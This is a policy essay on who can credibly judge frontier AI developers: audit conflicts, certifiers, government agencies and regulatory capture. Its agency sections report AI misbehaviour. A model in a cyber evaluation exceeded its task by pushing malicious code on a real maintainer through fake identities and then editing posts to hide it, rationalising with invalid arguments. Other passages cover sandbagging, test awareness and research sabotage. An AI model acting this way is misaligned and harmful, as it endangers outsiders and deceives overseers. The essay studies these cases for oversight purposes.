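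The experiment could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every selected plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no re-checks could take the fee and invent the readings. If auditors were re-checked but plants still chose whom to hire, auditors known for leniency would still win clients.

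The study lasted only two years, and the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Even so, Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now chooses the auditor, so neither officials nor companies can influence the choice.

### A certified breast implant

Product certification has the same conflict of interest, and a certifier can also miss fraud if it examines a company's procedures more closely than its product. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Around 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

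Under European law, PIP could not sell its implants without a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, mostly private companies, that national governments designate to assess products. The EU's AI Act also uses them for some AI systems. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company.

TÜV had to inspect PIP periodically and assess its design documents and quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave the company time to hide the industrial silicone. In those years TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

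A German patient sued TÜV, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The patient then lost in Germany's highest civil court.

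A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the ruling in 2015, and France's highest court sent the case back in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV negligent. Litigation like this makes the cost of exposure hard for an auditor to predict and delays it by a decade or more.

Under the European Court of Justice's ruling, TÜV had to look further only if it had evidence of a problem, and it was unlikely to find such evidence without looking further. Staged access to an AI model would have the same weakness if the judge had to wait for suspicious outputs before getting more access.

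The EU closed much of this gap with a new medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and normally test product samples. For the riskiest devices, they also check, where appropriate, that the manufacturer bought enough approved material for the number of products it made. That check might well have exposed PIP. The lead inspector must generally change after three years. Experts from other countries and the European Commission help assess each notified body.

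Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body. The stricter rules contributed to a shortage of certifiers, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines because many existing devices would otherwise have lost their certificates. Few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so strict requirements for AI auditors could cause a similar shortage.

### Who checks the certifiers

A national body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, usually accredits certifiers. The accreditation body reads a certifier's procedures, checks its staff's qualifications, looks for conflicts of interest and observes some of its audits. It keeps checking the certifier after accrediting it, and accreditation bodies from different countries assess one another.

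Certifiers pay for their accreditation, so accreditation bodies could face the same conflict of interest as certifiers. EU law reduces this risk by limiting each country to one accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other countries. A certifier that dislikes the body's decision generally cannot apply to a different one. AI developers face no such limit when they choose an evaluator.

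The closest thing AI has to an accredited certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. For instance, the organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and record how it deals with them.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and covers the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, under which a certifier may not approve a system that it helped to design. The certifier must use auditors who know enough about AI and its risks to judge the organisation, and must give them enough time to do so. An accreditation body can check that a certifier meets these requirements.

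But an auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 is competent to judge a management system, and neither standard sets a level of understanding that a developer must reach. A developer could get the certificate for an orderly process of assessing its model, even if it couldn't explain the model. TÜV's certificate for PIP's quality system had a similar weakness, because PIP's procedures could look sound while its implants contained the wrong silicone.

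Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the audit firm Schellman. The eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters began four months later. The certificate may not have covered the contractors' platforms. Even if it did, an audit that samples a company's procedures might easily miss one wrong software setting.

### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

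Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would be the most useful change. Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeat audits and the threat of losing the right to practise before the experiment, and reports were still often false. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from a company's managers to its independent directors, who still work for the company's shareholders. An AI developer's directors would be in much the same position if a strict audit threatened to delay an important model.

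Random assignment would need some changes to work for AI. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and they had only a few things to measure, so a new auditor could start at once. An evaluator of a frontier developer needs months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a client's books. For AI, this could mean a fixed term of several years during which the developer cannot dismiss the evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators to choose from, protection from dismissal would probably matter more than randomness.

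A common fund would be easier to arrange. A handful of frontier developers could pay into it at a rate that did not depend on the verdicts. The fund would have to cover the full cost of the work, because an underpaid auditor will skip the expensive parts. Someone would also have to stop auditors from selling other services to the developers. That ban could be a problem for a consulting firm, which might hope to earn much more from advising AI companies than from auditing them.

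### Nothing to re-check against

All of these remedies work only if someone can tell when an auditor is wrong. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same place and with the same kind of equipment. A PCAOB inspector can compare an auditor's files with written auditing standards, and the auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that the profession has developed since the 1930s. A chemist could have tested the silicone in a PIP implant.

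Even such standards leave room for judgement, as Andersen showed when it treated half a year's profit as immaterial. But an outsider could explain afterwards what was wrong with that decision. No comparable standard exists for understanding a model, so if two auditors disagreed about a developer's explanation, a third could not settle the disagreement by measuring again.

This affects the auditor's incentives as well as its accuracy. If nobody can show that a pass was wrong, the auditor's chance of being caught is close to zero until there is a disaster. If that chance is 1 percent in the example at the start, a false pass costs the auditor only $500,000 on average. That makes it the cheaper choice unless failing the developer carries less than a 2.5 percent chance of losing the $20 million client. Threats of punishment would then do little to deter false passes, so preventing them would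 depend almost entirely on the auditor's independence from the client.

Independence would remove the auditor's reason to favour the developer, but it would not give the auditor a reason to work hard. Gujarat dealt with this by paying auditors for accuracy, which requires a correct answer to compare their findings with. Parts of an AI audit have such an answer. A second team could repeat the auditor's experiments to see whether the results match. A supervisor could also give the auditor a model with a planted flaw and reduce the auditor's fee if it missed the flaw. Neither check would settle whether the developer understood its model well enough, and the auditor's pay could not depend on getting that question right.

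## What can government agencies do as judges of frontier models?

A government agency does not depend on developers for fees, and a law can give it powers that no private auditor has. But two of the three best-known agencies that deal with frontier models have no such powers of their own, and get access to a model before release only if its developer agrees.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. It grew out of a taskforce the British government set up in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The EU AI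 Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | £100 million for the original taskforce in 2023; more than 30 researchers by May 2024 | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand documents and access |
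| Power over a release | None | None of its own | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Expertise in interpretability | Does its own research | Publishes mainly on abilities and security | Can appoint outside experts |

Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself and has a right of access that includes source code. These are the strongest standing powers of the three, but they are too new to have much of a record. The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, which is different from requiring them to explain how a model works.

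UK AISI has the most visible expertise. It lists research on using models' internal activity to supervise them, a team that studies whether models are becoming harder to oversee, and another that attacks the monitors frontier companies use internally. AISI also ran the sandbagging game in which auditors could not reliably identify the models that were deliberately underperforming, so it knows how limited current tools are.

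### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 UK AISI tested whether seven models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran this cybersecurity challenge 122 times. To see the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as trusted testers are allowed to do. In ten of the runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

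In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

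AISI shares some of the blame. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic made a similar mistake with the badly configured tests that led to its own break-ins. AISI relied on old assumptions about a new model despite being a public body, but it shut everything down within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later.

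### How AISI investigated the cause

The institute then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked, which is closer to judging understanding than measuring hacking skill is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe restarting the task just before the model submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and used another AI system to simulate the internet so that nobody could be hurt. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

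After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But even after 16 edits, it went on to attack in every run the researchers observed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

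Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Human programmers who use Claude keep such files too, so the file was not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

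This is a better explanation than a plausible story based on the logs, because the experiments could have contradicted it. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence, the edits should have stopped it. But the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, neither of which they could verify. They suspected that training had favoured completing tasks over respecting limits, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

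### Two readings of the same improvement

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
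| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, the same day that AISI published its analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two. Both analyses found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer Anthropic models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test.

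AISI had good reason for doubt. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. When the models held back, Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while the newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Better training should produce that change, but a model that suspected a test might write the same thing, so the stated reasons do not settle the matter.

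Test awareness alone could explain the fall in the attack rate from 60 to 0.3 percent only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in 99.5 percent of runs (1 − 0.003 ÷ 0.6). This rough calculation assumes that Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. A share of 99.5 percent seems too high for test awareness to be the only cause, so training probably helped. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and the calculation does not show how often Mythos 5.1 would attack when it saw no sign of a test.

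The two organisations disagree less than they seem to, because training may have helped even if AISI cannot confirm it. They also shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. But if a law required Anthropic to show that it understood why the problem had gone away, the difference would decide the case, because Anthropic's reading would support release while AISI's would be a reason to ask for more evidence.

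AISI does not share Anthropic's commercial interest in the answer, but it also does not know how Anthropic changed the training. One way forward would be to suppress the newer models' awareness of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview in April, but AISI would need white-box access to do this itself. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

Two judges could also agree about everything a model did but disagree about whether it was misaligned, because people disagree about what should count as misalignment. Anthropic at first described break-ins by its own models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The essay *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* replies that a model that attacks real targets because it unreasonably believes they are simulated could be seriously misaligned,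 depending on the details. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states that it is in a simulation.

### When a developer says no

In September 2026, between the incident and the two analyses, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The article does not name the model or give Anthropic's reason, but it reports fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models in future. On the same day, Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access.

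Anthropic may have had a respectable reason for refusing, since an AISI test had recently exposed strangers to attacks by one of Anthropic's models. The refusal did not end their cooperation, as AISI's October results include Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But AISI could only complain about it, which left the agency in no better position than an auditor whose client had chosen someone else.

Access can also vary between companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes alignment tests in which AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. By October, AISI had the full reasoning of every model in the Mythos 5 investigation, including OpenAI's. A voluntary arrangement can therefore improve, but while access is uneven, a company that shares more may look worse than one that shares less.

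### The American framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order creates no mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have imposed without relying on an existing law or getting Congress to pass a new one.

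That same month the government stopped a release without any new law, when it used export controls to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the episode chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent trigger was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

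Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

The administration finished the framework in early August but showed it only to the companies it had invited to take part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property as well as access. The order classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities, but it does not require the rest of the framework to be secret or public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It therefore does little about the advanced Chinese models that worry the administration.

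The White House has not explained the secrecy. It declined to comment to Axios and did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Publishing the cyber tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, which is a clear reason to keep the tests secret. But that reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds on which officials might object to a release.

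Critics on the left and the right object to the framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the previous administration's approach. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from both sides had jointly asked for the text. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

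"De facto licensing" seems a fair description for the largest American developers, because any company that watched Anthropic lose its two best models in June would hesitate to turn down a voluntary review. The term fits other companies less well, since they could hardly stay out of a true licensing system. Semafor reported industry concern that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework.

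The government's choice of models to review also matters. Tech Policy Press argues that the amount of computing used in training is a convenient first filter but a poor measure of danger, since a developer can stay below the limit or make a model much more capable with a little extra training afterwards. It recommends that reviewers also consider dangerous abilities, later changes and the method of release. Later changes would also complicate a requirement that developers understand their models, because a small change after the review could make a developer's explanation out of date.

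A licensing law might be especially hard to write if it required developers to understand their models. If American courts treated a language model's output as protected speech, the law would probably need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal, and the government would have to justify each refusal. "Adequate understanding" is not yet a clear standard, so a developer that was refused a license could argue that the agency had made up the test during the review.

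### Powers and handicaps of the state

Events in June showed that a government can take a model off the market within days. METR could not have done that, and an accredited auditor could do so only if the law required its approval for release. A government can also compel a company to hand over records, a power the EU now has.

Some evidence is available only to people with security clearances. An agency can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or with attacks that intelligence services have seen. AISI already shares work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Such evidence is valuable for judging whether a model is dangerous but less useful for judging whether anyone understands it because, as far as anyone knows, the intelligence services have no secret theory of how language models work.

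An elected government also has a better claim than a company or a charity to decide how much risk the public should bear, since a badly understood model could harm people who never used it. But a secret framework weakens that claim, because voters can hold the government responsible only if they know what it decided and why.

Agencies struggle to hire the people they need. AISI has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what frontier developers pay experienced researchers. Some people will accept lower pay for public work, and AISI seems to have found good ones, judging by its publications. An agency that had to judge every release would need many more researchers, including interpretability specialists, who are scarce everywhere.

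A government agency would also need to work faster. AISI published its explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour 87 days after discovering the incident, and it had concentrated on one kind of behaviour. The American framework allows up to 30 days for everything. AISI had to repair its security at the same time, and a second investigation would probably go faster. But an agency that started from nothing when a developer submitted its model would still have little chance of checking an explanation properly, so it would need to begin during training.

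Of these problems, political direction is the hardest to solve with money. The James Madison Institute warns that a choke point designed with good intentions will become a tool of political power for a later administration. It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, in which developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would give officials less power to abuse. But CAISI, like AISI in September, would have no way to compel a developer that declined.

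### Whether any agency has judged understanding

There seems to be no public case of an agency deciding whether a developer understood its model well enough. Most government testing measures what a model can do, such as whether it can complete a simulated cyberattack. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. As far as anyone outside the government can tell, the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models concerned a weakness in their safeguards.

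UK AISI has gone furthest beyond this by testing what models tend to do when they have an opportunity to misbehave, which it calls a significantly harder scientific problem. UK AISI reported that, when given the chance to continue sabotaging research, Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was more likely to hide this by producing output that did not match its reasoning. Such results can show that a developer has a problem, but not whether the developer understands its model.

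The Mythos 5 investigation came closer to testing the developer's understanding because AISI looked for the causes of the model's behavior. But AISI built its own explanation of the model without grading Anthropic's. It could have used the same experiments to do both by first asking Anthropic to predict how many edits would stop Mythos 5 from attacking, whether an explicit instruction would work, and how the newer models would behave if they saw no sign of a test. Anthropic could have recorded its answers before either side saw the results. If its researchers had expected the first few edits to be enough, AISI would have had direct evidence that they did not understand their model, without having to settle every question about how the model works.

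## When do regulators lose their independence?

Even a government agency that takes no money from developers could come to serve their interests. People often accuse regulators of such capture, but it is hard to prove.

### What counts as capture

According to the R Street Institute's summary of the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 argument, small, organised groups lobby the legislators who oversee their industry to get rules that benefit them. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of a few companies but cost each customer only a few dollars, so only the companies organise. In AI, the result might be a requirement that only the largest developers could afford to meet.

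In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter argue that companies now probably try to weaken regulation more often than they use it against competitors. An AI agency weakened in this way would accept superficial explanations of models from all developers.

Moss and Carpenter count regulation as captured only if it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore say what would have served the public and show that the industry deliberately steered the regulator away from it. Wallach calls this test exceptionally demanding in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book Moss and Carpenter edited. The editors admit in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy.

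Some famous examples of capture look weak under this test. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers took this as proof that established stations had captured it. But engineers and radio manufacturers also opposed the change, while some broadcasters were its strongest supporters. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, is harder to dismiss because some of its officials took bribes. Even so, its preference for producing more energy had broad public support, so the industry may not have needed to corrupt anyone to get it.

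Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having no regulation. Let B be the regulation's benefits, K its costs and C the loss caused by capture. In the simplest version, the regulation is worth keeping as long as

B − K − C > 0

If regulation has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, losing 30 of the benefits to capture still leaves a net benefit of 30, but losing 70 leaves a net harm of 10. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture, which causes net harm, is rare. If so, the likelihood of some capture at an AI agency is not enough reason to leave the decision to developers. However, an unjustified approval could be worse than none if it led people to stop watching a model they would otherwise have distrusted.

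The strict test is more useful for deciding whom to blame than for choosing a judge, because a regulator that favours the industry by honest mistake is as unreliable as one that the industry has deliberately influenced.

### How influence reaches a regulator

Companies can lobby an agency's officials, or the legislators who control its budget and powers. An agency may also depend on money from the companies it regulates. The US Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug companies, and Carpenter thinks the fees have let the industry shape the debate about regulation and have led to hurried, lax reviews. A public agency that charged AI developers for each assessment could have the same problem.

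Regulators can also lose their independence through past or future jobs in the industry. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it, and one who used to work there may still see things its way.

A regulator may also depend on a company's information. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled a regulator that knows much less than the company about a complex policy. The company can use this advantage to get more favourable rules, even if the regulator is honest. McCarty argues that the result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, so a decision that favours industry does not by itself show that industry has captured the regulator.

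Regulators may come to think like the people they regulate, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. They may identify with a company's staff, defer to executives with high status, or avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. They can do this while sincerely believing they serve the public. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet the strict definition of capture.

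### The same banks under different examiners

American banks can to some extent choose their regulator, which makes it hard to measure how lenient a regulator is. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched regulators after its existing ones began to scrutinise its business more closely. A regulator's banks might therefore do badly because weak banks chose it, rather than because it was lenient.

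Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose their next examiner. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners took turns inspecting many state-licensed banks. They usually switched every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, regardless of the bank's condition. Both groups applied the same rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). If they were equally strict, each group should have made about half of the downgrades.

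| Changes in ratings, 1996–2010 | Federal examiners | State examiners |
|---|---:|---:|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners were stricter on all six parts of the rating. The difference was largest for bank management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. A standard of "adequate understanding" for AI models would give an examiner at least as much discretion.

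Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their books in the six months before the federal examiners arrived, so the ratings probably understate how much the examiners differed.

The ratings alone do not show whether the federal examiners were too strict or the state examiners too lenient. But more banks failed in states where the gap was larger, and banks there had more trouble repaying the government's bailout money after the 2008 crisis. Agarwal and colleagues also found that individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation larger were 40 percent more likely to get into severe trouble later. These correlations do not prove that leniency caused the failures, but they all suggest that the state examiners acted too late.

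The local economy was the most important explanation. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 percent larger. State officials seem to have been lenient with banks to protect local jobs and credit, when weak banks most needed attention. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the department's budget made a clear difference.

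Several measures of corruption, including convictions of public officials, did not explain the gap. State examiners were more lenient with large banks, which pay the state higher fees, but large banks also employ more people and are harder to understand. So most of this leniency would probably not count as capture under the strict test, though it may have been costly.

### When examiners leave for the industry

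Examiners who hope to join the companies they oversee may try to please them, which is the usual worry about staff moving between a regulator and an industry. But they may also have a reason to be strict and to learn the work well, if companies prefer to hire examiners who have found problems that others missed.

Agarwal and colleagues used the online CVs of former state examiners to calculate how many had gone on to jobs in finance. States where more examiners made this move were stricter, contrary to the usual worry that they would be more lenient. A one-standard-deviation difference in the share who moved was associated with a difference of about 25 percent in the gap between state and federal ratings. This is probably because banks hired capable examiners, who were also better at finding faults.

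This is good evidence that not every move to industry corrupts a regulator. It is weaker evidence about any particular official, because a few examiners could trade favours for jobs even in a state whose examiners were strict on average. AI also has far fewer employers than banking, so an evaluator who upset two or three developers might lose access to many of the best-paid jobs in the field, whereas an examiner who upset one bank could apply to thousands of others.

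### Supervisors inside the banks

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, and its supervisors have often worked on the banks' premises. Amodei cited this kind of arrangement when he proposed embedded evaluators. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed let David Beim, a finance professor, investigate what had gone wrong with its supervision.

Beim's 2009 report found a culture of groupthink at the New York Fed, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014). Managers made decisions by consensus, and layers of review weakened the findings. Examiners were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors. Some people thought supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so less aggressive in looking for problems and following up on them.

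One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that senior Fed officers asked Beim to remove this quotation. He refused and kept it in a footnote. Five years after his report, the opening remarks in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* cited new complaints from former employees and suggested that the New York Fed had gone "back to business as usual".

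This evidence comes from what staff said, without a comparison with supervisors who worked elsewhere, so it cannot show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks. Moving examiners out of the banks would not have fixed many of the faults Beim described, because those were in the New York Fed's own offices, where managers softened what examiners had found.

Unlike bank supervisors, whose findings usually stay confidential, METR's team at Anthropic can publish its conclusions and object publicly to redactions. But METR's staff already had social ties to people at AI companies, and now the team also shares offices with the people it assesses. The team needs this contact to learn what Anthropic's researchers do and do not understand. Colleagues who never work at Anthropic could reduce the risk to the team's independence by reviewing the evidence separately, before they hear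 the team's opinion.

### How AI companies influence policy

Frontier AI has three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), make regulatory capture more likely: fast innovation, a large gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and a concentration of resources.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

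| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---:|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers show what experts worry about. They do not show how often each channel changes a decision.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 ways companies may capture AI regulation and reports 249 examples from 100 news articles. Most commonly, companies shaped public debate, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, or avoided or disputed existing laws. The paper also gives examples of people changing jobs, such as Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it.

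Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. They also use the term much more broadly than Moss and Carpenter do. A company that argues publicly against a law has tried to influence policy, but showing capture would also require evidence that a regulator changed its decision and that the change was bad for the public.

Interest groups outside the AI industry might also put pressure on an AI agency. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, media companies and many others. An agency with a vague standard could use that standard to protect these groups, for example by finding that a developer did not understand a model well enough to sell it as a legal adviser.

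### Judging a developer with its own tools

An agency that judged whether a developer understands its model would be especially at risk of depending on the industry for information. To judge whether a chemical plant pollutes a river, an agency can buy equipment that the plant did not make and hire chemists who never worked there. This is much harder with AI, because AI companies developed many of the tools for explaining frontier models and employ many of the people who know how to use them. The field's ordinary vocabulary, such as "features" and "circuits", also comes largely from their research.

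Independent academics do not fully solve the problem. The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, quoted by Birhane and colleagues, argues that companies control so much of the field's tools and software that "they make the water in which AI research swims". A professor may also need a company's models or computing power to do any research. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel warns of "informational capture" if companies alone judge what regulators need to know.

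An agency could approve a poorly understood model even if nobody lobbied it, offered its staff jobs or hid anything from it. Suppose the only well-developed measure of understanding is the share of a model's internal activity that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct. The developer recommends this measure in good faith, and the agency's new staff learned to use it when they worked for the developer. Everyone considers a score of 90 percent impressive, even though earlier experiments showed that autoencoders can reconstruct data well while missing most of its true features.

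McCarty's model assumes that the company fully understands the social costs of what it does. A bank might nearly meet this assumption when it knows that a loan is bad. A frontier developer may not know why its AI model misbehaves, in which case even complete honesty would not give the agency the right answer. Rules against lobbying would not solve this problem. The agency would need researchers who could develop their own tests, and enough access to discover that a popular method was wrong.

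### When the government wants a particular answer

Political direction is a separate threat because an agency can be independent of the industry and still obey a minister. In a study of American mine safety, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected the regulator's actions beyond the mining industry's own influence. They describe this as voter-approved, pro-business government, which is different from capture. If an elected government openly decides to accept more risk, its agency is arguably doing its job by following that decision.

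A political decision about acceptable risk should not change the factual finding about how well a developer understands its model. A government may allow a model that its developer barely understands, perhaps for fear of falling behind China, but it should not tell its experts to report that the developer understands the model well.

The bank study suggests that this danger can arise without corruption. State examiners were more lenient with banks when the local economy was weak. A national agency could similarly become more lenient with its own country's developers whenever they seemed to be falling behind foreign competitors. A government that dislikes a company can also press the agency to treat it more harshly, and a secret process like the American framework could hide either kind of bias.

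### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Rotation helps detect leniency but did not prevent it here. Without rotation, Agarwal and colleagues could not have separated differences between examiners from differences between banks. Before the 1994 law, federal and state agencies supervised many of these banks at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with similar banks whose supervision did not change, and found that ratings became more lenient after the federal and state agencies began to take turns. Having two examiners at once seems to have been stricter, although it cost more. This evidence concerns rotation between agencies, and rotating individual examiners within one agency might work differently.

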